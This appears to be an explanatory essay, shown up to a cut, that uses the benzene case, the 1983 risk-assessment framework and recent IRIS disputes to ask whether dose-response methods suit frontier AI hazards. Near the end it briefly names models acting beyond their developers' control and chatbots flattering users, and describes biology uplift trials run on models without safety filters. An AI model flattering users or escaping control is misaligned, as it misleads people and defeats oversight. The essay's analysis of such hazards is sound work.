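# Does dose-response risk assessment fit frontier AI hazards?

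## The Benzene decision and the 1983 report

Risk assessment means estimating, from evidence, how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. US agencies that regulate chemicals have done this in four steps since the 1980s. Hazard identification determines whether a substance causes a given harm. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the probability of harm. Exposure assessment estimates who is exposed to the substance, how much and for how long. Risk characterization combines the results into a statement of the risk and its uncertainty. Whether the same steps could support a judgment about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) depends a good deal on where the steps came from and what people designed them to do.

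A hazard is something able to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, for example, uses "cancer hazard" to mean an agent capable of causing cancer. Risk is the probability of a harm together with its severity, under stated conditions. A sealed drum of benzene is a hazard, and the risk depends on who opens it, how often, and how long they breathe the vapor. In 1978 a federal agency had good proof that benzene was a hazard and wrote a rule without estimating the risk. The lawsuit that followed changed how American regulators work.

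### The benzene limit

Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. Since 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had limited benzene in workplace air to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over an eight-hour day. OSHA's research arm thought this limit was low enough to prevent noncancerous blood disorders. But during the 1970s, a series of studies linked heavy exposure to leukemia. One study of people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia.

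Those workers had breathed more benzene than workers did in the 1970s. There was very little evidence about exposure at or below 10 ppm. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that only one study pointed to extra leukemia at those levels. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers declined to call this proof, because the three had probably handled other suspected carcinogens during their careers and there were no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

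OSHA filled the gap with a policy of presuming that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress had told the agency to set limits on toxic materials so that, as far as feasible, "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". From the presumption and the statute, OSHA concluded that it had to set the limit at the lowest level that industry could technically reach and financially survive, and it settled on 1 ppm. When it proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. It issued the final standard on February 10, 1978.

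The presumption drew on the view of some scientists that one molecule of a carcinogen could react with DNA and start a tumor years later. Industry witnesses replied that the body may break the molecule down, repair the DNA or destroy the mutated cell. Some scientists on both sides agreed that each person probably has a threshold below which benzene will not cause cancer, but thresholds seem to vary widely and nobody could measure them. Even industry's witnesses therefore accepted that only zero exposure would eliminate all risk for every worker.

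OSHA estimated that the rule would cost about $266 million in engineering controls and around $200 million in the first year's operation, then $34 million a year. It would lower exposure for some 35,000 workers. OSHA did not estimate how many lives the rule would save. It said that it could not draw a dose-response curve from the data it had, and that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

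An industry witness did draw a dose-response curve for benzene. He testified that, even with the most cautious extrapolation to low doses, current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to use the estimate. It considered the exposure records too poor to support a curve, and it found the estimate hard to reconcile with the deaths already on record. The Ohio study alone had found seven excess leukemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years. OSHA added that it had to choose the most protective limit anyway because no safe level was known.

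The industry's sponsors meant their figure of two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers to look small. It equals one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about one for every 2,000 if that rate held over a 45-year career. OSHA could have argued that this was already too many, but it didn't because it read the law as not requiring that argument.

### What the plurality required

The oil industry sued, and a federal appeals court struck the limit down. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four, but the five justices disagreed on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined in full and Justice Lewis Powell joined for the most part. It was a plurality opinion, meaning that it had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Justice William Rehnquist voted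 with them on a separate ground. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency to choose between lives and costs, a choice legislators must make themselves.

Stevens started from the 1970 Act, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some danger, but few people would call either unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. Before OSHA can issue any permanent standard, therefore, it must find that a significant risk exists and that a change in practices would remove or reduce it. This requirement is the core of the decision, and four justices signed on to it.

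Two concerns led to this reading of the Act. OSHA's research arm had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and under the agency's theory each one, once confirmed, would justify regulation as strict as industry could bear, however small the danger. Stevens also wrote that if the Act let OSHA regulate without quantifying a risk enough to call it significant "in an understandable way", Congress might have delegated more power than the Constitution allows, and he preferred a reading that avoided that problem.

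Stevens spoke for only three justices on the burden of proof, since Powell did not join that part of the opinion. He placed the burden on the agency, because whoever proposes a rule normally bears it. Congress can shift the burden, as it had in pesticide law by requiring manufacturers to establish that their products remain safe, but it had not done so for workplaces. OSHA therefore had to show, with substantial evidence (enough relevant evidence in the record to support the finding), that benzene at 10 ppm was at least more likely than not to pose a significant risk.

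"More likely than not" applies to the claim that the risk is significant, not to a worker's chance of falling ill, and a significant risk can be quite small. Stevens wrote that if the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will kill someone through cancer, the risk is plainly not significant. But if gasoline vapor containing 2 percent benzene would kill one in a thousand of the people who regularly breathe it, he thought that a reasonable person could well call the risk significant and act to reduce it. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not specify where between them a risk becomes significant.

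Justice Stevens wrote that the requirement to show a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability and did not need anything close to scientific certainty. Where the science was unsettled, it could use conservative assumptions and err on the side of overprotection, provided that a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. It could also use animal experiments, as it had in an earlier rule on vinyl chloride, which relied on tests in which 100 of 200 exposed animals died within 11 months. The agency could order air monitoring and medical tests for workers below the limit to check its assumptions, and tighten the limit later if they were wrong. In a footnote, Stevens accepted that although the size of a risk is a matter for evidence, calling it "significant" rests largely on policy.

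Despite this latitude, OSHA lost because, in Stevens's words, it "did not even attempt to carry its burden of proof". Stevens considered three reasons OSHA might have had for rejecting the industry estimate of two lives lost every six years. It might have believed the true toll was higher, considered those two lives worth saving, or thought the number irrelevant. OSHA's view of the law permitted the third reason, and the agency had made no findings that would support the first two.

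Powell did not go that far, because he thought OSHA had made a finding of sorts when it judged the danger serious enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. For him, the question was whether the record supported that finding. He thought it was close but decided against the agency, partly because he believed that costs must also bear a reasonable relation to benefits. He was more permissive than the appeals court about numerical estimates. In his view, an agency must use the best known techniques for estimating risk where they exist, but if it can show with substantial evidence that they are too imprecise to give a reasonable figure, it may find a significant risk on the weight of expert testimony.

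### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by three colleagues, thought the plurality had invented its threshold. He pointed out that clauses like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" are common in regulatory statutes and that the Court had always read them as a general demand for reasonableness. In his view, Stevens had used one to override a specific instruction about toxic materials. Congress had debated that instruction at length and softened it by adding the word "material" and moving the words about feasibility, but nobody in the debate had mentioned the clause on which the plurality relied.

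He also defended the record. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days and collected more than 50 volumes of exhibits. If it had been applying a blind policy, it could have noted that benzene is a carcinogen and stopped there. Instead, it explained why the numbers were missing. Leukemia from benzene can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, and lower exposure lengthens the delay. Few employers had measured their air decades earlier. The law had only recently required employers to keep exposures close to 10 ppm, so direct evidence on the range between 1 and 10 ppm would not be available for years.

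Marshall's main objection was that any dose-response curve for benzene at low doses would rest on "necessarily arbitrary" assumptions. He argued that requiring one would either stop OSHA from acting or push it to present guesses as measurements, and that workers would meanwhile bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Stevens replied that this misread the facts of the case, because OSHA had rejected dose-response methods at least partly because it believed the law required absolute safety, and not simply because the methods had failed.

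Both men had a point, and they disagreed less in practice than their tone suggests. Marshall acknowledged that the plurality might accept the same 1 ppm limit if OSHA reviewed the evidence, made conservative assumptions and declared the risk significant. OSHA later wrote a second benzene rule, this time supported by a calculation of the risk. Marshall also noted that Powell and the four dissenters together made five justices who rejected the idea that an agency may not regulate a risk it cannot quantify. That count combines separate opinions and is not a holding of the U.S. Supreme Court, but it is a reason not to read the case as always requiring a calculation, which matters for any hazard that is hard to quantify.

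### The committee's four steps

The dispute over benzene was one of many. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun estimating cancer risks at low doses in the mid-1970s, and manufacturers, scientists and public-interest groups criticized their decisions. When FDA action threatened to remove the sweetener saccharin from the market, Congress passed a special law to keep it on sale. Congress also ordered a study of how agencies assess risk, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. The council is the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Its chairman, Frank Press, listed the disputes behind the request in his covering letter: saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation, asbestos and air pollutants.

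The committee worked from October 1981 to January 1983. Congress had asked it more about institutions than about science. The committee opposed separating the people who assess risks from the people who make policy, and it opposed having one body do the assessments for the whole government. It did support uniform guidelines for all agencies. It found that the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganizing agencies would not fix. Laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known chemicals for their ability to cause cancer, and scientists had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans.

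The committee defined its terms because experts were using the same ones to mean different things. Its definitions have outlasted most of its advice. Hazard identification determines whether a particular chemical is "causally linked" to a particular health effect. OSHA had completed this step for benzene and leukemia, and industry did not dispute it. Dose-response assessment determines how the magnitude of exposure relates to the probability of those effects. This usually means extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to people. OSHA said it could not do this for benzene, but the industry witness did.

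Exposure assessment determines the extent of human exposure, before or after regulators impose controls. The benzene record included measurements for this step. In one survey of 496 petrochemical workers, 53 were exposed to between 1 and 5 ppm and only seven to between 5 and 10 ppm. Risk characterization describes "the nature and often the magnitude of human risk, including attendant uncertainty". "Likely to be appreciable" is a very weak risk characterization, while "at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers" is a stronger one that still needs its uncertainty spelled out.

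The National Research Council committee wrote that risk assessments contain "some or all" of the four steps. An assessment may stop after hazard identification if it finds no harm, or if a statute or policy lets the agency act on the hazard alone. Congress had passed such a law in 1958, the Delaney clause, which bars food additives that cause cancer in animals at any dose. The committee also counted qualitative statements of risk as risk assessment, and acknowledged that quantitative estimates are "not always feasible". It was writing about chemicals and human health, mostly cancer. It thought its conclusions applied "in some degree" across environmental health, but did not claim that they applied more widely.

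The report's other lasting contribution was to distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the facts to describe the health effects of exposure. Risk management is the process of deciding what to do, which involves weighing the assessed risk alongside engineering, cost, law and politics, and making value judgments about how much risk is acceptable. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their reasoning and documents, but not to assign them to separate organizations, because assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other.

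The 1983 committee also acknowledged that risk assessment is not pure science. The evidence runs out at many points, and the assessor must then choose among several defensible ways to continue, a choice that may involve policy. The committee recommended inference guidelines, or default assumptions, which are rules fixed in advance for bridging a given gap, such as which mathematical model to use at low doses. An agency that publishes its defaults beforehand is harder to accuse of bending them to reach the answer it wants. OSHA's presumption that no carcinogen has a safe level was also a default. The court objected to OSHA using it in place of a finding about the size of the risk.

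### How the decision and the report fit together

Later accounts often join the two events into one story, with some justification. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) describes the Benzene decision as "one important impetus" to the development of the techniques. OSHA had at first refused to quantify risks because it believed its statute did not allow it, and the decision reversed the agency's practice. Richard Merrill, a law professor who had sat on the 1983 committee, wrote twenty years later that the decision "effectively mandated" risk assessment by regulatory agencies. Boyd (2023) quotes this remark in *With Regard for Persons*, a critical history of the whole development.

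The decision gave quantification legal force, though strictly speaking only under one statute that governs one agency. The committee's report, which grew out of a wider set of disputes, supplied the structure and vocabulary but had no legal force. Agencies adopted these by choice. EPA issued cancer guidelines along the recommended lines in 1986, and the framework spread from there to hazardous-waste sites, drinking water and pesticide residues. It has also shown some weaknesses. *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice* recounts how the council itself, in a 2009 update, took up complaints that assessing one chemical at a time misses the combined burden on people who live with many.

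Under the 1983 committee's definitions, a finding of "significant risk" combines assessment and management, so an assessor could not make it through assessment alone. Estimating the size of the risk is assessment, and judging that it is too large is management. Stevens's footnote in the Benzene decision makes the same division, requiring evidence for the estimate and allowing policy to inform the judgment. An agency that wants its finding to survive review has to do both and distinguish the estimate from the judgment.

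Boyd, a law professor at UCLA, thinks the turn to quantitative risk assessment was a mistake. He says that before 1980 agencies used simpler and more cautious methods, such as dividing the lowest harmful dose by a safety factor. Quantitative risk assessment raised the amount of evidence they needed before they could act, and opened endless arguments over data and models. Industry groups had pushed for it with that effect in mind. Boyd overstates the committee's position when he writes that it called for a "strict separation" of assessment from management, since it rejected separate organizations and asked for communication in both directions. His larger complaint, that requiring numbers when they are scarce favors whoever benefits from delay, is harder to dismiss and is close to what Marshall had predicted.

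Numbers are scarce for frontier AI, and its hazards differ from one another more than two solvents do. People may misuse a model to cause mass harm, and a model may act in ways that its developers and operators cannot control. Repeated everyday use may also harm people over months or years, and this is the closest of the three to what happened to workers who breathed benzene.

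## How a dose-response curve becomes a risk estimate

OSHA reissued the 1 ppm benzene limit in September 1987, now with a numerical risk estimate. The rule, *Benzene* (1987), also added a 5 ppm limit for short exposures and took effect that December. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the trade magazine The Synergist, OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. That was ten times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens had thought a reasonable person might well act on. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of what industry could feasibly achieve, and this time the limit stood.

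The estimate of ten deaths per thousand people breathing 1 ppm of benzene comes from a calculation, not a direct count. The calculation starts with workers who breathed far more benzene, fits a curve to their deaths, extends the curve down to 1 ppm and multiplies by the length of a career. Each step involves choices, and one of them matters far more than the rest.

### Fitting a curve to the workers

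The best human data on benzene come from workers at Ohio factories that made Pliofilm, a rubber film. *Benzene toxicity and risk assessment, 1972-1992* describes a consensus on this and notes that OSHA and EPA both based their estimates largely on these workers. Researchers measure the workers' exposure in ppm-years, the concentration of benzene in the air multiplied by the years spent breathing it. For example, 10 ppm for 40 years is 400 ppm-years.

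Rinsky and colleagues (1987), in *Benzene and leukemia*, estimated this total for each worker and compared the number of leukemia deaths with the number expected from ordinary death rates. Below 40 ppm-years the ratio was 1.09, close to normal. It rose to 3.2 between 40 and 199 ppm-years, to 11.9 between 200 and 399, and to 66 at 400 or more. The rise is steep and orderly, but it rests on only nine leukemia deaths. A 45-year career at today's limit also comes to just 45 ppm-years, near the bottom of the range, where the data are weakest.

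The dose estimates are uncertain too. EPA's *Carcinogenic Effects of Benzene* (1998) reports that no air measurements exist from before 1946. Most of these people worked there before then, including most of those who later died of leukemia, so researchers had to reconstruct their exposures. One team assumed that the instruments of the period read as much as 50 percent too low and that people worked 51 hours a week, not 40. Both assumptions raise the estimated exposures, which makes benzene look less dangerous because the same deaths correspond to more benzene.

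With doses and deaths in hand, an assessor fits an equation. EPA had used two in 1985:

Relative risk: expected deaths = a × E × (1 + b × d)

Absolute risk: expected deaths = E + (a + b × d) × Y

Here E is the number of leukemia deaths expected in a group of workers at ordinary death rates, d is the group's average dose in ppm-years, and Y is the total years of follow-up across its members. The term a accounts for differences between the workforce and the general population that benzene doesn't cause. The potency, b, is how much each extra ppm-year adds to the risk. Statisticians treat the deaths as random counts and choose the values of a and b that best fit all the groups at once.

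In the first equation, benzene multiplies a person's existing chance of leukemia. If 7 people in 1,000 would die of leukemia anyway, doubling the rate adds 7 deaths. In the second equation, benzene adds the same amount whatever the person's starting chance. Using the early Ohio data, EPA estimated the lifetime risk for someone who always breathes 1 ppm of benzene at 41 in 1,000 with the first equation and 18 in 1,000 with the second.

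### Extending the curve to low doses

Most regulation concerns doses below the range of the data, so the assessor picks a point of departure, the dose from which to extrapolate. A common choice is the benchmark dose, at which the fitted curve reaches a small, fixed response, such as an extra risk of 10 percent. Assessors usually use the lower confidence limit on that dose to allow for the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

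The linear no-threshold model draws a straight line from the point of departure to zero:

extra risk at dose d = (response at the point of departure ÷ point of departure) × d

Halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero carries no extra risk. The threshold approach assumes that the body can tolerate some amount without harm, and it divides the point of departure by safety factors, which EPA calls uncertainty factors:

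acceptable dose = point of departure ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × ...)

Suppose a chemical causes an extra risk of 10 percent at 100 units a day in an experiment. The linear model gives a risk of one in a thousand at 1 unit. With a combined safety factor of 100, the threshold approach uses the same experiment to make 1 unit the acceptable dose. A regulator who used the linear model and wanted a risk of one in a million would have to set the limit at 0.001 units, a thousand times lower.

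Real data on benzene show the same sensitivity. EPA reviewed 96 analyses of the Ohio workers by a single researcher, who varied the disease, the exposure estimates and the form of the curve. Across all sets of exposure estimates, straight-line models gave a lifetime risk of 7.1 to 25 in 1,000 from continuous exposure to 1 ppm. Curved models gave risks as low as 0.086 in 1,000. At 1 part per billion (ppb), a thousandth of that dose, the estimates ranged from 86 in a trillion to 26 in a million, a difference of about 300,000-fold.

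The bottom figure is consistent with risk rising with the square of the dose, because the risk falls by a factor of a million when the dose falls by a factor of a thousand, from 1 ppm to 1 ppb. Both kinds of curve can pass near the same nine deaths and still diverge at lower doses.

If 100 million people breathed 1 ppb all their lives, which is less than the typical city air in the surveys EPA cites, the straight-line models would predict roughly 700 to 2,500 leukemias among them. The lowest curved model would predict less than a hundredth of one case. The choice between a straight line and a curve therefore matters far more than the long dispute over how much the Ohio workers breathed. EPA found that, assuming a straight line, that dispute and the others move the answer by no more than a factor of five from its existing estimate.

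### Dividing by safety factors

EPA also uses the threshold approach for benzene's harms other than cancer. EPA's *Benzene; CASRN 71-43-2* (1988), a toxicity database entry last revised in the 2000s, starts from a study of 44 workers who breathed benzene and 44 matched workers who did not. The most sensitive sign of harm was a fall in lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. Lymphocyte counts averaged 1,900 per microliter of blood in the unexposed workers, 1,600 in the less exposed half of the benzene group and 1,300 in the more exposed half.

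There was no obvious point at which a lower count became an illness, so EPA set its benchmark at a drop of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much healthy people vary. The fitted curve reached that benchmark at 13.7 ppm, with a lower confidence limit of 7.2 ppm. EPA then converted the lower limit into an equivalent daily oral dose. It expressed 7.2 ppm as 23 milligrams per cubic meter, then adjusted for the share of a day's air that workers breathe on the job and for a five-day week, which gave 8.2 milligrams per cubic meter. EPA assumed that a person weighs 70 kilograms and breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day, and that absorption through the lungs is half as efficient as through the gut. The resulting dose was 1.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

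EPA then applied four safety factors. It divided by 3 because the benchmark itself corresponded to a mild harm, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, by 3 because the workers' exposure had lasted only 6.3 years on average, and by 3 because nobody had done certain studies of reproduction and development. These multiply to 270, which the agency rounds to 300. Dividing the benchmark by 300 gives 0.004 milligrams per kilogram per day, which EPA calls the reference dose.

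The agency also ran the calculation from three other starting points, two of them based on rodents given benzene by stomach tube for two years.

| Starting point | Dose (mg/kg/day) | Divide by | Reference dose (mg/kg/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, lower limit on the benchmark dose | 1.2 | 300 | 0.004 |
| Workers, lowest dose with a visible effect | 1.2 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Male rats, lower limit on the benchmark dose | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.0007 |
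| Rats and mice, lowest dose with a visible effect | 18 | 3,000 | 0.006 |

The answers differ by a factor of about nine, which is closer agreement than one might expect from such different evidence. This is partly because weaker evidence requires larger uncertainty factors. Moving from animals to people requires a factor of 10, and so does starting from a dose that visibly did harm. The rat benchmark has a weakness that isn't visible in the table. It lies far below 50 milligrams per kilogram, the smallest dose any male rat in the experiment received, so EPA had to extrapolate below the tested doses to get the benchmark, then extrapolate again from there.

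A reference dose also provides less information than a risk estimate. EPA describes it as a daily exposure "likely to be without an appreciable risk" over a lifetime, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten. It doesn't give the probability of harm at twice that dose, or at ten times, so OSHA could not have used one to predict deaths.

An intermediate option, the margin of exposure, divides the point of departure by people's actual exposure. For benzene and leukemia, EPA was fairly confident of a raised risk at 40 ppm-years of workplace exposure, equivalent to breathing 120 ppb continuously for a lifetime. Average personal exposure in its surveys was 4.7 ppb, which gives a margin of about 26. For someone who spent a lifetime in a smoky bar, the margin would be 10 to 15. This method avoids guessing the shape of the curve, but leaves the decision-maker to judge whether a margin of 26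 is enough.

### From a curve to a number of deaths

To predict deaths among workers, OSHA has to assume how long they are exposed. In a later rule on a form of chromium that causes lung cancer, OSHA (2006) explained that it had always assumed a working life of 45 years, from age 20 to 65. Its estimates of the risk from chromium were roughly proportional to the duration of exposure, so five years at a given level carried about a quarter of the risk of twenty. The wording of the Act suggests assuming a long career, since it protects a worker who is regularly exposed for "the period of his working life".

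If risk is also proportional to concentration, OSHA's estimate of 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm implies about 100 per 1,000 at the old limit of 10 ppm. An outside study, *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, combined three sets of worker data and reached a similar estimate of 44 to 152 leukemia deaths from 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm, evidently per 1,000 workers.

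EPA's estimates look lower than OSHA's once they are adjusted for working hours. EPA's linear range of 7.1 to 25 per 1,000 assumes that a person breathes 1 ppm day and night for 76 years. Someone who breathes 1 ppm only at work, for 8 hours a day, 5 days a week and 50 weeks a year over 45 years, takes in about 14 percent as much, which lowers the range to roughly 1 to 3.4 per 1,000. The two agencies' estimates therefore differ by a factor of three to ten, although both relied largely on the same Ohio workers. OSHA would probably still have found a significant risk using EPA's linear estimates, since all of them are about one in a thousand or higher. With the same adjustment, the lowest curved model gives about one in 85,000, which would have made that finding much harder to defend.

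A total in ppm-years also gives all exposure equal weight, whenever it happened. *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality* reanalyzed worker data and found that the effect of benzene faded with time since exposure. If that is right, benzene breathed thirty years ago adds less to a worker's present risk than the same amount breathed more recently, and a risk estimate based only on the total will be partly wrong.

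The last step multiplies individual risk by the number of people at each level of exposure. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* did this for about 238,000 workers in seven kinds of job. About 9,600 of them breathed between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 breathed more. The study estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987, when the industry's lawsuit and its aftermath kept the old limit in place, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukemia deaths. Although the range is wide, it is expressed in deaths, which a court or a legislator can weigh against a cost in dollars.

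### Why agencies need default assumptions

Extensive research on benzene has not settled the shape of its dose-response curve. EPA set out the competing arguments in 1998. The case for a threshold still included the body's defenses and DNA repair, which industry witnesses had raised against OSHA's first rule, but it now included newer arguments too. Benzene seems to damage whole chromosomes more than single genes, and some of that damage may require many molecules acting together. Benzene may also have to poison the blood-forming cells before leukemia can start, and such poisoning probably has a threshold.

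There are also good replies to these arguments. The body sometimes repairs damage incorrectly. Some people have developed leukemia after benzene exposure with no record of earlier blood damage, although doctors may have missed it. The tests that showed no chromosome damage at low doses are not very sensitive. Most importantly, everyone is already exposed to benzene, because it is in food, cigarette smoke and city air. EPA calculated that ordinary background exposure puts about 10,000 molecules of it into the body for each bone marrow cell. If this exposure already uses up the body's defenses, any further benzene increases the harm roughly in proportion to the added dose.

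The straight line drawn down from heavy exposures may even underestimate the risk at low ones. Benzene does its damage after the body converts it into other chemicals, and that conversion levels off above about 25 ppm. Heavily exposed workers may therefore have suffered less harm per unit of benzene than lightly exposed workers would.

EPA concluded that the evidence could neither rule out a straight line nor establish a curve. It kept the straight line because that was its default. Without a default, it would have had to choose among the 96 analyses case by case, with the affected companies watching, or give no estimate. Later evidence has tended to support some risk at low doses. *Exposure to benzene at work and the risk of leukemia*, which pooled many worker studies, found a significantly raised risk even in the groups with low exposure. This gives some support to EPA's caution, although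 a raised risk at low workplace exposures is weak evidence about the risk at 1 ppb.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The linear model has been used and disputed longest in radiation protection. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to reconsider both its reliance on the model and its rule that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The rule follows from the model, because if every dose carries some risk, every avoidable dose is worth avoiding. The order calls the model scientifically unsound and says it makes plants guard against radiation below natural levels. It directs the commission to consider fixed limits instead. Changing the limits requires a rulemaking, which the order gave the commission until November 2026 to finish.

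Trump signed a second order the same day, on the quality of federal science, and it led to a similar dispute over chemicals. EPA has published toxicity values through its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) since 1985. The benzene reference dose is one of them. IRIS covers the first two of the four steps, hazard identification and dose-response, and regulators inside and outside EPA combine its values with their own exposure estimates. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, called for an end to the program (Bloomberg Government, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026).

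Two months later, in the memo *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi (2026) moved hazard and dose-response work to the offices that write EPA's rules. He told those offices to review past decisions that had used IRIS values, and ordered a disclaimer on the IRIS website saying that the values are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits. He did not forbid use of the values, and the existing assessments stay public. NAM, the manufacturers' association, nevertheless welcomed the memo as the closing of the IRIS program.

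Fotouhi's main technical complaint is that cautious assumptions compound, and simple probability supports him. Suppose an estimate is the product of three independent, similarly uncertain factors, and for each the assessor picks a value that has only a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, as is usually assumed when factors multiply, the combined estimate has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being too low. Nobody chose that level of caution, which results from three separate choices that each looked moderate.

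His leading example is weaker. Critics say that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilizes medical equipment, is at least 10,000 times lower than the amount the human body produces naturally. But Fotouhi attributes at most a factor of five to the two assumptions he names, the choice of model and the use of an upper confidence limit, so correcting for both would still leave the value some 2,000 times below natural levels. Natural levels are also not necessarily harmless, an objection that applies to the complaint about natural radiation too. The comparison does show that nobody could detect the predicted cancers against the background.

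So far the memo has mostly created legal uncertainty. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised state and tribal programs to decide whether to keep using IRIS values or develop their own. EPA's press office told ProPublica that the directive would not put people at risk, and that any change to a permit or standard must involve public participation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* describes a bill that would bar EPA from relying on any of the more than 500 completed assessments when it writes rules.

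The institutional fight reflects an old disagreement about what defaults do. Critics say they present policy as science. Fotouhi lists the judgments inside a dose-response value: which safety factors to apply, how large a response counts as harmful, whom to protect and what shape of curve to use. He is right that these are partly policy, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell. EPA's 1985 benzene estimate was a single figure, 26 in 1,000, that averaged four results from three groups of workers without showing how widely those results could vary.

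The defenders would fix that by stating the defaults openly, as the 1983 committee recommended. The 1998 benzene report comes close to this. It gives a range, identifies the most important assumption and presents the case against it, so readers who reject the straight line can see how much the estimate would change. Fotouhi's plan still requires such judgments, but each office will make its own. Former EPA officials, in the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected*, expect inconsistent methods for the same chemical. Goldhaber, in *Adios, IRIS*, acknowledges that the offices may gain flexibility and more current science, but sees the same danger. The defenders' argument seems stronger. Fotouhi's complaint that cautious assumptions compound is a reason to change particular defaults, which is easier when they are public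 and apply across the agency.

### What a usable curve requires

For all this quarreling, benzene is one of the easier cases. Its curve was possible because several things were true at once:

- The agent was stable. Benzene in 1940 was the same molecule as benzene in 1987, so old deaths could inform a new rule.
- Researchers could put every worker's dose on one scale, in ppm-years, even where they had to reconstruct it.
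- The outcome was countable, and ordinary death rates showed how many leukemias to expect without benzene.
- Many people had separate exposures. One worker's leukemia did not cause another's, so each life counted as a fresh observation.
- There was some reason to trust the curve below the data, from biology or, failing that, from a default that the agency had stated and could defend.

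## Capability evaluations and controlled trials as hazard identification

Hazard identification must be complete before anyone can draw a dose-response curve. It was complete for benzene and leukemia before the lawsuit began, but it is still under way for frontier AI. The evidence on AI consists of tests of models on their own, trials comparing people who have a model with people who don't, and incident reports.

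A test of a model alone measures capability, or what the model can do on an assigned task. A trial measures uplift, or how much using the model increases a person's chance of success. An incident shows what a model, or a person using one, did to people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

The 1983 committee's definition links a particular agent to a particular effect, but people still dispute which effects to look for from AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the vocabulary of safety engineering to AI and notes that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. Some researchers count only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large, and who would decide. This cutoff confuses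 hazard with risk, since benzene causes leukemia whether it kills one worker or a thousand. It also excludes smaller harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users.

### Tests of the model alone

Most of the evidence on frontier AI hazards comes from capability evaluations and controlled trials, because such tests are quick and cheap. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. The report describes systems becoming competitive with human experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. On one test of practical virology questions, a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialties.

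A score like that shows that the model has the knowledge and can apply it to a question. How close this comes to harm depends on the hazard. A model with internet access can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so a test in which it breaks into a practice network is close to a real attack. A model can't handle laboratory equipment, so a good answer about virology can make people sick only if someone with bad intentions, materials, skill and time acts on it, and the test includes none of these. Some researchers ask experts to convert benchmark scores into probabilities of harm, but the conversion is the experts' judgment, not a test result.

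Tests on cells in a dish are a close counterpart in toxicology. They are also quick and can reveal how a chemical might do damage. But a chemical that damages DNA in a dish may do no harm in a body that breaks it down first, so regulators want evidence from whole animals or, preferably, from people.

### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. The trial, run in the summer of 2025, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Earlier trials of this kind had involved ten people or fewer. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

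The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally add. The staff who scored the work did not know who had used a model.

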